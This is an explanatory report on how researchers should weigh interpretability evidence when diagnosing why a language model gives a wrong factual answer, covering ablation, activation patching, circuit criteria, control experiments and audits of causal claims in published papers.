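# Evidential standards for a mechanistic account of a factual recall failure

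## What a factual recall failure is and how researchers look for its cause

A factual recall failure is a wrong answer to a factual question that a language model must answer from its weights, with no document or search result to draw on. For example, a model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" has failed to recall the fact. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training. They contain no table where someone could look up Australia and find a missing or incorrect entry. The model computes its answer through many steps of arithmetic, and the wrong word by itself doesn't show which step caused the error.

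Mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, tries to find the cause of a recall failure. Researchers record a model's internal values during a run, change some of them, and observe how the answer is affected. Some then claim that particular internal components, working in a particular way, caused a class of recall failures. This report calls such a claim a diagnosis, and the components it names the blamed components. To judge a diagnosis, a reader needs to know what the components are, how a model usually produces a correct answer, and that several different faults can produce the same wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

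### The parts of a transformer

Almost all the language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer $l$ and each token position, the model adds two things to the vector it already has:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

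Here $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The running total $h$ is the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a channel that every component reads from and writes to. Components only add to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the input and every component's contribution, leaving aside some rescaling between layers. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single component contributed to "Sydney".

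Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's stream. At the word "is", a head in a late layer might put most of its weight on "Australia" and copy information from that position. An MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Each number in the longer list is the activity of one neuron. Because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, researchers often look for the cause of a failure in directions, meaning patterns spread over many numbers, rather than in single neurons. A direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept is called a feature.

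After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In the Australian case, the outcome depends on whether "Canberra" or "Sydney" has the higher logit at the word "is".

### How a correct answer comes about

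Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave the standard account of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, based on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The account has three steps. First, MLPs in the early layers add attributes associated with the subject ("Australia") to the vector at its position. These might include Canberra, Sydney, kangaroos and the dollar. Next, information from the words that express the relation ("the capital of") moves to the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use that relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

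Researchers found evidence for enrichment by converting the subject's vector into a ranking of vocabulary words and counting how many of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share of such words rose through the layers to nearly half. Zeroing the MLP outputs for ten consecutive early layers in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

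Geva and colleagues traced the movement of information with attention knockout, which prevents the last position from attending to chosen words over a window of layers. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. When they studied extraction, they found that in 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last position whose top-ranked word was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. That word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting it rather than passing along a word already at the top.

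This is a good account of the typical case in two models, but nearly a third of the GPT-2 queries showed no extraction by attention, and the account may not carry over to other model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the expected dependence on early MLPs, while early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. However, two of their methods disagreed. Restoring the early attention activations in a damaged run recovered much of the right answer, yet cutting the same layers out of a restored run hardly hurt recall. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the cutting method failing to suppress attention properly, and a blunter intervention, zeroing the outputs, supported the importance of attention. Their explanation is plausible,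 but it means the location of recall in these models depends partly on which method one trusts.

A larger gap for explaining errors is that both groups selected questions the models answered correctly, about 1,200 per model for Geva and colleagues and 100 for Choe and colleagues. Knowing how a model arrives at "Canberra" as Australia's capital does not establish where its computation diverges when it answers "Sydney" instead, though researchers have since proposed that errors divide into failures of the same two stages, enrichment and extraction.

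### Four faults behind one wrong answer

Suppose first that the model never stored the fact. Perhaps its training data seldom paired Australia with Canberra, or the model was too small to retain the pair. Then no component holds the answer, and rearranging the model's activity on this question would not be expected to produce it. The explanation lies in training, and the possible fixes are more data, a larger model, or an edit that adds the fact.

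The model may instead have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it, so that another prompt produces "Canberra" and this one does not. Researchers then have to explain what differs between the two runs, and a repair has to improve retrieval rather than store the fact again.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to measure how errors divide between failures of storage and failures of recall in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check storage, they gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question in that context. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the direct order and two reversed (as in "Canberra is the capital of which country?"). They sampled eight responses each time and required more than half of the gradable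 ones to be right.

The strongest models tested, among them GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even when allowed to think by generating intermediate text before answering. Small models had stored fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts never stored fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures grew. Obscurity also affected recall more than storage. For Gemini-3-Pro, storage differed by 5 points between facts from the most and least visited pages, while direct recall of stored facts differed by about 21 points.

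The 26–34% measures unreliable access and should not be read as a rate of wrong answers. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on at least one of two tasks, but it counted as known only if the model passed all four questions. If a model names Canberra whenever asked for Australia's capital and fails only a reversed question, the fact is therefore classed as "not recalled". The effect of thinking is better evidence that the two faults really differ. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, against at most 20% of those that failed the storage test.

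In a third kind of failure, the model retrieves the right answer but favors a wrong one. "Canberra" is active inside the model, but the link between Australia and its largest city is stronger, so "Sydney" gets the higher logit. An explanation then has to account for why the signal for "Sydney" is so strong, as well as why the one for "Canberra" is weak. The repair would be to weaken the link to Sydney in this context, or to give the word "capital" more influence over the choice.

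Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for this pattern by writing descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and adding one fact that ruled out one of them. In one example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model that answers "Einstein" has followed the familiar association despite the word "not". Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the names were the only answer options. Many of the errors occurred even though the model answered the relevant factual questions correctly when asked them separately.

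Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one when training data contain the wrong association often enough. But the derivation assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the result. Their evidence is also behavioural: a correct answer to a separate question shows that the model stored the fact, but not that the fact was active during the run that went wrong. Only measurements inside that run could distinguish a competing association overriding the fact from a failure to retrieve it.

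Finally, the model may have had no usable answer and should have declined. This is unlikely for a question about Australia, but plausible for one about the mayor of an obscure village or the capital of a country that does not exist. The fault then lies in the part of the computation that determines whether the model answers at all. A successful repair would make the model answer "I don't know", and researchers would judge it partly by how many good answers it also suppressed. The same failure can also count as a missing fact, because a model that guesses at a fact it never stored has arguably gone wrong twice. The two faults need separate repairs, since teaching the model the missing fact does not stop it from guessing about others. Common scoring methods can hide the failure to decline. Calderon and colleagues, for example, exclude unattempted answers from their accuracy figures, which suits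 their purpose but gives a model no credit for declining when it should.

### Reading the model and changing it

Researchers use two kinds of tools to tell these faults apart. The logit lens and probes only read the model's activations during a run, while ablation, activation patching and steering change them.

The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the model and passes it through the output layer, as though the computation had stopped there. Applied at the word "is" in a middle layer, it might rank "Canberra" first, with "Sydney" overtaking it a few layers later. That pattern would suggest that a competing answer overrode the correct one. If "Canberra" never rose in the ranking, the fact may be missing from the model, or the model may have failed to retrieve it. The readings can mislead, because middle layers may not encode information in the format that the output layer decodes.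 Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that for a model called BLOOM, the top-ranked word in more than half of the early layers is often just the input word.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the coming answer will be correct. High accuracy means that the information is present in a form the classifier can use, but the model itself may not use it, since activations can contain information that no later layer uses. A powerful enough probe can also succeed by exploiting noise, so careful researchers train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing them with an intervention.

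Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average value, and runs the rest of the model as usual. If the answer changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the component mattered to the error. However, the later layers may never have received a zero from that component in training, so the answer might change simply because the zero disrupted the run. Averages are safer, but they can also be values the component never normally produces. For example, if its normal values lie around a circle, their average is at the centre.

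Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, which avoids the need for invented values. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The capital city of France is" and the same prompt about Italy. One component's activation is copied from the Italian run into the French one to see how far the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". Studying a recall failure requires a slightly different pair. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" to the original prompt but "Canberra" when the wording is "Australia's seat of government is the city of". A researcher can copy the vector at "Australia" from the successful run into the failing one. If the answer becomes "Canberra", that vector carries a difference that affects the answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the vector from the failing run can cause the error in the successful one.

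Steering adds a vector to the model's activations, or scales them up or down, during a run. The vector is often a multiple of the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. If adding a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers changes the model's answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra", then that direction can influence the answer, but this doesn't show that the original error arose along it. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

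None of these results is enough by itself to diagnose the failure. How much each can contribute to a diagnosis depends on four tests: necessity and sufficiency, prediction, repair, and agreement between methods.

### Scoring an intervention

Interventions often shift the balance between two answers without changing which one wins, so researchers need a graded measure. The usual one is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the wrong answer and that of the right one:

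$$D = \ln \frac{P(\text{Sydney})}{P(\text{Canberra})}$$

Softmax divides every word's exponentiated logit by the same total, so the total cancels in the ratio. $D$ is therefore the logit of "Sydney" minus the logit of "Canberra", which many papers call the logit difference (often with the sign reversed). It is positive when the wrong answer is more probable than the right one and zero when the two are equally probable.

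Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.15, so $D = \ln(0.45/0.15) \approx 1.10$. A researcher ablates one attention head, and the probabilities change to 0.30 and 0.40, so $D = \ln(0.30/0.40) \approx -0.29$. The head was contributing about 1.39 to the wrong answer's lead, and without it "Canberra" is more likely than "Sydney".

Ablating a different head lowers the probability of "Sydney" by four fifths, to 0.09, and that of "Canberra" to 0.03. The ratio is still 3, so $D$ has not changed. The head supported both cities equally, perhaps by promoting Australian place names in general, and did not affect the choice between them. Measuring only the probability of "Sydney" would make this ablation look like a success. Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference for this reason, and add that raw probability can fail to detect components that suppress the correct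 answer.

$D$ does not show how much of the probability has gone to other words, which is 88% in the last case. An intervention could push $D$ well below zero while the model answers "Melbourne" or produces nonsense. A study that reports only the log ratio should therefore also report how often the right answer was the most probable one. When the model splits a long name into several tokens, researchers often score only the first, so they cannot distinguish two candidates that begin with the same token.

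## Four tests for a proposed cause, and how each can mislead

Suppose a researcher proposes that the "Sydney" error occurs because a group of late attention heads gives too little weight to the word "capital" and so copies Australia's best-known city to the last position instead of its seat of government. The same fault should then cause errors about other countries whose capital is not their most famous city. To test this, the researcher can remove or introduce the alleged fault, predict errors on new questions, repair them, and repeat the work with a different kind of intervention.

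### Removing the fault and introducing it

The test of necessity starts from questions that the model answers wrongly. The researcher puts the blamed components into the state they would have without the fault, leaves everything else alone, and counts how often the right answer appears. For the heads above, that could mean copying in their outputs from a run where another wording produced "Canberra". Let $\text{fix}(S)$ be the share of wrong answers that become right when the researcher corrects the components $S$. The quantity to report is

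$$N = \text{fix}(S) - \text{fix}(R)$$

where $R$ is a matched random control: the same intervention on the same number of randomly chosen components in the same layers. The control matters because almost any disturbance turns a few wrong answers into right ones. If $N$ is close to zero, the diagnosis has failed the test.

The test of sufficiency starts from right answers and introduces the fault. Here $\text{induce}(S)$ is the share of right answers that turn into the particular wrong answer that the diagnosis predicts:

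$$U = \text{induce}(S) - \text{induce}(R)$$

The diagnosis passes this test if weakening the heads' attention to "capital" makes the model answer "Sydney" for Australia and "Istanbul" for Turkey. If the model instead answers "Melbourne" or produces nonsense, the intervention has only damaged the model.

A common experiment resembles the sufficiency test but shows much less. Researchers ablate a component in runs that would have ended in a right answer, and errors appear. This shows that the component supports recall, but not that the model's natural errors arise there. If late heads copy capitals to the last position, zeroing them will cause errors about France, Italy and Australia alike. But in the run that produced "Sydney", those heads may have worked as usual on a subject vector that never contained "Canberra". The researcher therefore also has to show that the heads are in the faulty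 state more often in natural failures than in successful runs.

The necessity test can mislead in a similar way, because activations from a successful run may already carry the answer. If the early layers failed to put "Canberra" into the subject's vector, the heads had nothing to copy, but pasting in their outputs from the successful run will still produce "Canberra". A component between the real fault and the output can therefore pass the test. One check is to restore only the heads' inputs and let the heads compute their own outputs. If "Canberra" then appears, the fault probably lies upstream of the heads.

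Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relate such gaps to a ladder of causal questions devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (does A go with B?), the middle one is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top one is counterfactual (in this very case, would B have been different if A had been?). Activation patching usually gives an average effect over a set of prompts, which belongs on the middle rung. Researchers often go on to describe the patched components as "the mechanism", which implies that this prompt would have had a different output without them:

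$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is a single prompt, $y$ is the output, and the subscript means the researcher has set the components' activations to zero. Joshi and colleagues argue that such a claim needs a model of what stays fixed. A researcher can easily run the same prompt with and without a single edit, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated. It is harder to decide whether later layers should be allowed to change in response to the edit.

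Later components can respond strongly when researchers ablate a head. Some that had contributed little may take over part of its function, so the answer stays the same. McGrath and colleagues described this in 2023 as the Hydra effect, and Joshi and colleagues cite their paper in arguing that several pathways may each be sufficient. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't rule out a component as a cause. A head may have made "Sydney" the top answer in the original run even if "Sydney" remains the top answer without it. To detect this, a researcher can measure the effect first with later components frozen at their original values and then with them allowed to change. If the log ratio $D$ between the wrong and right answers falls by 1.4 in the first case and by 0.3 in the second (invented figures), backup components have restored 1.1 of the wrong answer's lead.

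### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In some diagnoses, the proposed cause is a whole circuit, meaning a set of components and the connections between them. Wang and colleagues (2023) set out three criteria for judging circuits in a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built statistical tests on similar ideas in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

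A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when researchers replace the signals from everything outside it. If $s$ is a score for the task, such as the logit difference, one measure is

$$F(M, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(M(x)) - s(C(x))\big|$$

This is the average gap between the scores of the model $M$ and the circuit $C$, so a lower value is better. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Shi and colleagues test for this by removing the circuit and checking whether the score of the remainder still varies with the full model's score. If it does, the circuit is missing something relevant. A circuit is minimal if it has no unneeded connections. To test for this, they remove a connection from the circuit and compare the effect with that of removing a connection from a random path that they added and assume to be useless.

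A circuit can meet one criterion and fail another. The whole model, treated as one circuit, is perfectly faithful and complete but far from minimal. A small circuit can be faithful but incomplete when a backup route to the same answer lies outside it.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning their designers had written the computation into the network, and both passed every test. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed completeness and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The "Mary" circuit and one for comparing years failed all three tests. About half the connections in the year circuit, and a fifth of those in the "Mary" circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Even so, both circuits were significantly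 more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so they included components that matter to the task.

Shi and colleagues found that removing the "Mary" circuit or the year circuit did more harm than removing the entire model when they replaced the removed activations with ones from an altered prompt. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

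The criteria measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, so a faithful circuit for the Australian question must give the model's wrong answer, "Sydney". A circuit derived only from correct completions has not been tested on errors. Even a circuit that reproduces the error does not show which of its parts is faulty, because it also includes the components that process "Australia" correctly.

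### Forecasting errors before checking the answers

A diagnosis can easily fit the errors that inspired it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish an explanation's accuracy from its fruitfulness. Accuracy is the probability $P(x_T \mid E)$ that an explanation $E$ gives to the data it was fitted to, and fruitfulness is the probability $P(x_I \mid E)$ that it gives to data unavailable when it was made. They compare the two to a model's performance on training data and on a test set.

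To test a diagnosis prospectively, the researcher first settles on it, then examines the model's activations on unseen questions and flags those where the fault is present, all before anyone checks the answers. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 unseen questions and gets 400 wrong. The researcher flags 300 of the 1,000 and then tries a repair.

| Measurement in the invented example | Count | Rate |
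|---|---|---|
| Errors among all questions | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Errors among flagged questions | 240 of 300 | 80% |
| Share of all errors that the flags catch | 240 of 400 | 60% |
| Share of right answers that the flags catch | 60 of 600 | 10% |
| Flagged errors that the repair fixes | 120 of 240 | 50% |
| Flagged errors that a matched random control fixes | 24 of 240 | 10% |
| Unflagged errors that the repair fixes | 16 of 160 | 10% |
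| Right answers that the repair breaks | 12 of 600 | 2% |

The flags are informative, because the 300 flagged questions contain 240 errors, while a random 300 would contain about 120. The forecast would have failed if the error rate among flagged questions had been near the 40% expected by chance. But another 160 errors were not flagged, so the diagnosis cannot explain all of the model's factual errors.

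Researchers often summarise a forecast with the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random error above a random correct answer, counting ties as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Here each question has only two possible scores, flagged or unflagged. The error is flagged and the right answer is not in $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ of pairs, and the two tie in $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.42$, so

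$$\text{AUROC} = 0.54 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.42) = 0.75$$

None of this shows that the flagged state causes the errors. Models make more errors about obscure subjects, and a set of heads might behave differently on obscure subjects for reasons unrelated to the answer. The researcher would then have found a detector of obscurity. As a control, the researcher can forecast errors from the question alone, using for instance how often people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. If this forecast is as accurate as the flags, looking inside the model has not improved the prediction. The researcher can also compare questions whose subjects are equally well known. Retraining the detector helps too, because one that relies on different neurons each time is a poor guide to a cause.

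A stricter test is to predict which wrong answer the model will give. If obscurity were the cause, we might expect the model to fail on Australia's capital, but we would have no reason to expect "Sydney" over "Melbourne". The diagnosis about late heads predicts "Sydney", because it implies that the model will name the most famous city.

### Repairing the errors

If the repair removes the alleged fault, the same intervention tests both necessity and repair, but a successful repair must also leave other behavior unchanged. Four rates matter: the share of diagnosed errors it fixes ($r_d$), the share a matched random control fixes ($r_c$), the share of other errors it fixes ($r_o$), and the share of right answers it breaks ($b$). For a specific repair, $r_d - r_c$ and $r_d - r_o$ are large and $b$ is close to zero.

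In the invented example, $r_d - r_c$ is 40 percentage points. The repair fixes 120 flagged errors, but an arbitrary disturbance of the same kind would be expected to fix about 24 of them. That leaves 96, or 24% of all 400 errors, compared with the 60% that the researcher flagged. The half of the flagged errors that the repair doesn't fix may have a different cause, or the repair may be too weak, or backup components may have undone it.

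The repair fixes 10% of unflagged errors, the same rate as the random control on flagged ones. This suggests that the repair has no special effect outside the diagnosed class, though a careful study would also run the control on unflagged errors. If the repair had fixed half of the unflagged errors too, it would have been a general aid to recall and poor evidence for this diagnosis. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 72.4%, with 2% breakage. But if all 12 broken answers were among the 60 that the researcher flagged by mistake, the repair would have spoiled a fifth of that group. A study should therefore report the breakage rate separately for flagged and unflagged answers.

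The fix rates also have sampling error. With 240 questions, the 95% interval is about 44% to 56% for a fix rate of 50%, and about 6% to 14% for a rate of 10%. A single random control is also a weak comparison, since it could include an important head by chance. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for their comparisons. To test whether the repair generalizes, the researcher should report separate results for new facts and for new wordings of old ones.

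A repair can also work without correcting the fault itself. Suppose the researcher adds a vector that favors the names of administrative cities. "Canberra" overtakes "Sydney" and "Ankara" overtakes "Istanbul", whether the fault lay in the late heads, in the early layers or in no single place. Likewise, a successful edit to a stored fact is weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

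A random control may not catch this, as Eftekharizadeh (2026) found. *What Would Falsify It?* tests whether models draw on the real cause of an answer when they explain it afterwards. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence in which an expert supposedly favored a wrong option, which raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the activations that represented the suggested option and tested whether changing it affected the model's explanation.

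In the strongest case, the direction predicted the suggestion very well ($R^2 = 0.95$), and its effect exceeded that of a random direction with matched geometry in all three repetitions. By the usual standard this was a success. But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the identical procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had favored. This meaningless direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The statistic to read, in Eftekharizadeh's notation, is

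$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the real intervention and $\Delta(I_0)$ that of a control that keeps everything about the procedure except the identity of the variable. The experiment did not concern factual recall, but the control transfers easily. A researcher with a repair for recall errors can shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the questions used to design it, build a second repair in the same way, and see how many errors that one fixes.

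Eftekharizadeh adds two precautions. The first is to report the size of the edits actually made, because directions of equal length can change the activations by different amounts. In a fourth model, one result beat its control, but the real and control edits differed in size, which weakens the causal interpretation. The second is to choose the intervention site, the controls and the rule for success before looking at the final test questions, and to analyse those questions only once. If someone tries repairs until one works, that success is weak evidence about the cause. A repair that fails against a good control leaves the proposed cause unestablished but does not rule it out, because the fault may still act through a route that nobody tested.

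### Agreement between methods

If the fault is real, evidence for it should appear under different methods. Suppose two methods each rank $n$ components, and $A$ and $B$ are their lists of the $k$ most responsible. Unrelated lists would share $k^2/n$ components on average, so the methods agree if the overlap $|A \cap B|$ is well above that. For lists of 10 out of 200 heads, the expected overlap by chance is 0.5. Interventions based on the two lists should also fix the same errors. The diagnosis is doubtful if the components identified as responsible change when the researcher switches from zero ablation to mean ablation, or from patching to ablation.

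Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that scoring by probabilities instead of logits can change which components rank highest, and that using a different altered prompt can change the result of activation patching. They recommend testing several sets of prompts and reporting how much the results vary. In Choe and colleagues' study of recall in Qwen models, restoring the activations of early attention layers and cutting those same layers gave opposite impressions of the layers' importance.

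The choice of replacement value can even determine which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size on faithfulness, the closeness of a circuit's output probabilities to the intact model's, and on accuracy, the share of unseen prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model (for the year-comparison task, a valid answer). When they replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was less accurate in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four automatic methods had found the circuits. They also generated a separate set of year-comparison circuits by swapping some of the published circuit's connections for connections outside it. In this set, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was less accurate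 in 4.4% of pairs when they used activations from other prompts and in 53.4% when they used zeros.

As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, some disagreement is unsurprising, because a small shift in probability can flip a close answer while a larger shift elsewhere changes nothing. They also measured the answers with part of the model replaced, so their benchmark itself depends on an intervention. But when they used zeros as the replacement, the preferred year circuits in the misranked pairs were on average 25.5 percentage points worse at giving valid answers, a gap too large for close answers to explain. They propose that the remaining components receive inputs unlike those of a normal run, so a circuit can score well by handling these unusual inputs. When they restored some of the normal signals, 96 of 100 persistent misrankings reversed. They had selected those 100 cases, so the result supports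 the explanation but doesn't show how often it applies.

Replacing an activation with zeros, an average or an activation from another prompt disturbs the inputs of the remaining components, so all three methods could agree and still be wrong. Similarly, a logit lens and a linear probe both assume that the model represents an answer along a fixed direction, so both could miss a fact stored in another form. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods could have failed for different reasons, for example when a patching experiment and a forecast on new questions implicate the same heads.

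### Incompatible explanations that pass the same criteria

Even perfect scores may not rule out all but one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepts either. Their outputs are identical, and the question was whether current criteria could identify which algorithm the network used.

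First they searched for circuits that reproduced the network's behavior without error, then for logical interpretations consistent with each circuit's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 explanations in all. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might implement their intermediate steps. They scored the matches by interchange intervention accuracy, which measures whether changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons have the same effect on the output. They found 159 minimal matches with a perfect score, including some for both algorithms.

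Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

It is unclear how far this result applies to language models. The networks were tiny, the tasks were logical functions of two inputs, and a model that must store thousands of facts may allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. It had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone, but was still far simpler than a language model. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Their result means at least that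 a perfect score on a causal criterion does not establish that an explanation is the only one.

Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how the same kind of network solved an algorithmic task. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Two diagnoses of "Sydney" could conflict in the same way, with one attributing the error to the subject's vector and the other to the late heads, even if the interventions behind each one work.

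### How much to demand

Some researchers would ask only for prediction and control. Nanda and colleagues, whose 2025 argument Joshi and colleagues discuss, propose judging interpretability by success on measurable tasks chosen to serve a larger goal. Others have defended a disputed method on similar grounds, arguing that even if an intervention acts through a normally dormant pathway, the resulting explanation may still help predict and steer the model. Someone who wants a model to make fewer errors about capitals might reasonably accept the repair in the invented example without caring whether it acts on the original fault.

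Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test task but fail on the others. If the repair works because it favors administrative cities, it might help with Australia and Turkey but worsen answers about a country's largest city. Results on known questions could be the same whether or not the repair works this way. In their view, a pragmatic researcher who expects results to carry over is already assuming something about the mechanism and would do better to say so.

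A stricter standard requires the evidence to single out one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit could achieve this, since a rival may have only one more component. They suggest stricter causal criteria, which would also require researchers to justify what they leave out of an explanation, or validation by many different criteria at once. They also ask whether uniqueness is attainable at all. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics have different starting points but yield the same predictions, so experiments can't distinguish between them.

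When the data do not decide, other grounds for preferring an explanation remain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several, including simplicity and being hard to vary. They call an explanation hard to vary if small changes to it cannot raise the value of

$$hv(E) = \log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is its complexity. Suppose the diagnosis about late heads fails for New Zealand, and the researcher adds an exception for island countries. If the amended version fits better by more than the added complexity costs, the original was easy to vary. If it does not, the exception is a patch without support. In practice $k$ depends on how one chooses to measure complexity, so the formula is better at exposing an obvious patch than at settling a close contest.

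A third requirement is to state assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a causal claim must specify the conditions under which the evidence would establish it. They name three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate a normally dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behavior of interest. A large patching effect does not by itself show that any of these conditions holds. Joshi and colleagues similarly ask researchers to state which rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish.

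Requiring a unique mechanism for a recall failure seems too strict when researchers cannot identify one even for XOR. Prediction and control are enough to claim that a repair works on questions like those tested. A causal claim requires more, and a fair minimum is to rule out the obvious alternatives. For the "Sydney" error, the possible explanations are that the model never stored the fact, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it but still produced another answer. Each implies different results from some experiment, such as restoring only the subject's vector, and a researcher can say in advance which result would count against the diagnosis.

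### Two audits of published claims

Lin and Liu examined whether papers state such identification assumptions, the conditions that would justify a paper's causal reading. In the first part of their audit, one coder searched the main texts of ten well-known papers across four kinds of method. None had a section devoted to these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Five papers treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support, and another three did so with caveats. The other two, which were mainly critiques of existing methods, distinguished the score from causal support.

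The second part covered 30 papers and used two coders, who saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no paper with a dedicated section, but they could hardly have found one from that material, so the result is weak evidence about the papers themselves. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Under a strict rule, 19 papers substituted a validation score for an assumption, and under a lenient rule, 26 did. Lin and Liu chose both samples by hand and do not present them as estimates for the whole field. The ten-paper audit is the better evidence, though it is small and had only one coder.

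Joshi and colleagues examined whether claims are worded more strongly than the methods allow. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each claim, and the method behind it, on Pearl's ladder. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% (95% interval roughly 44 to 63%) used language from a higher rung than the method. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because they drew a conclusion about "the circuit" from a patching result. For the three papers on where models store knowledge, the group closest to factual recall, the average rate was 50%.

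A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations with some human oversight, and seven models then repeated the classification from a standard prompt. Their rates ranged from 34.4 to 65.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 41.9% with the same prompt. Humans checked 43 claims, and 84% needed no correction. The rate depends heavily on how a few verbs are read. The coding rules put "encodes" on the top rung, even when hedged as "may encode", but the paper's checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association only. Recoding the claims that rested only on conventional phrases lowered the main figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say that the rate concerns language and should not count as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

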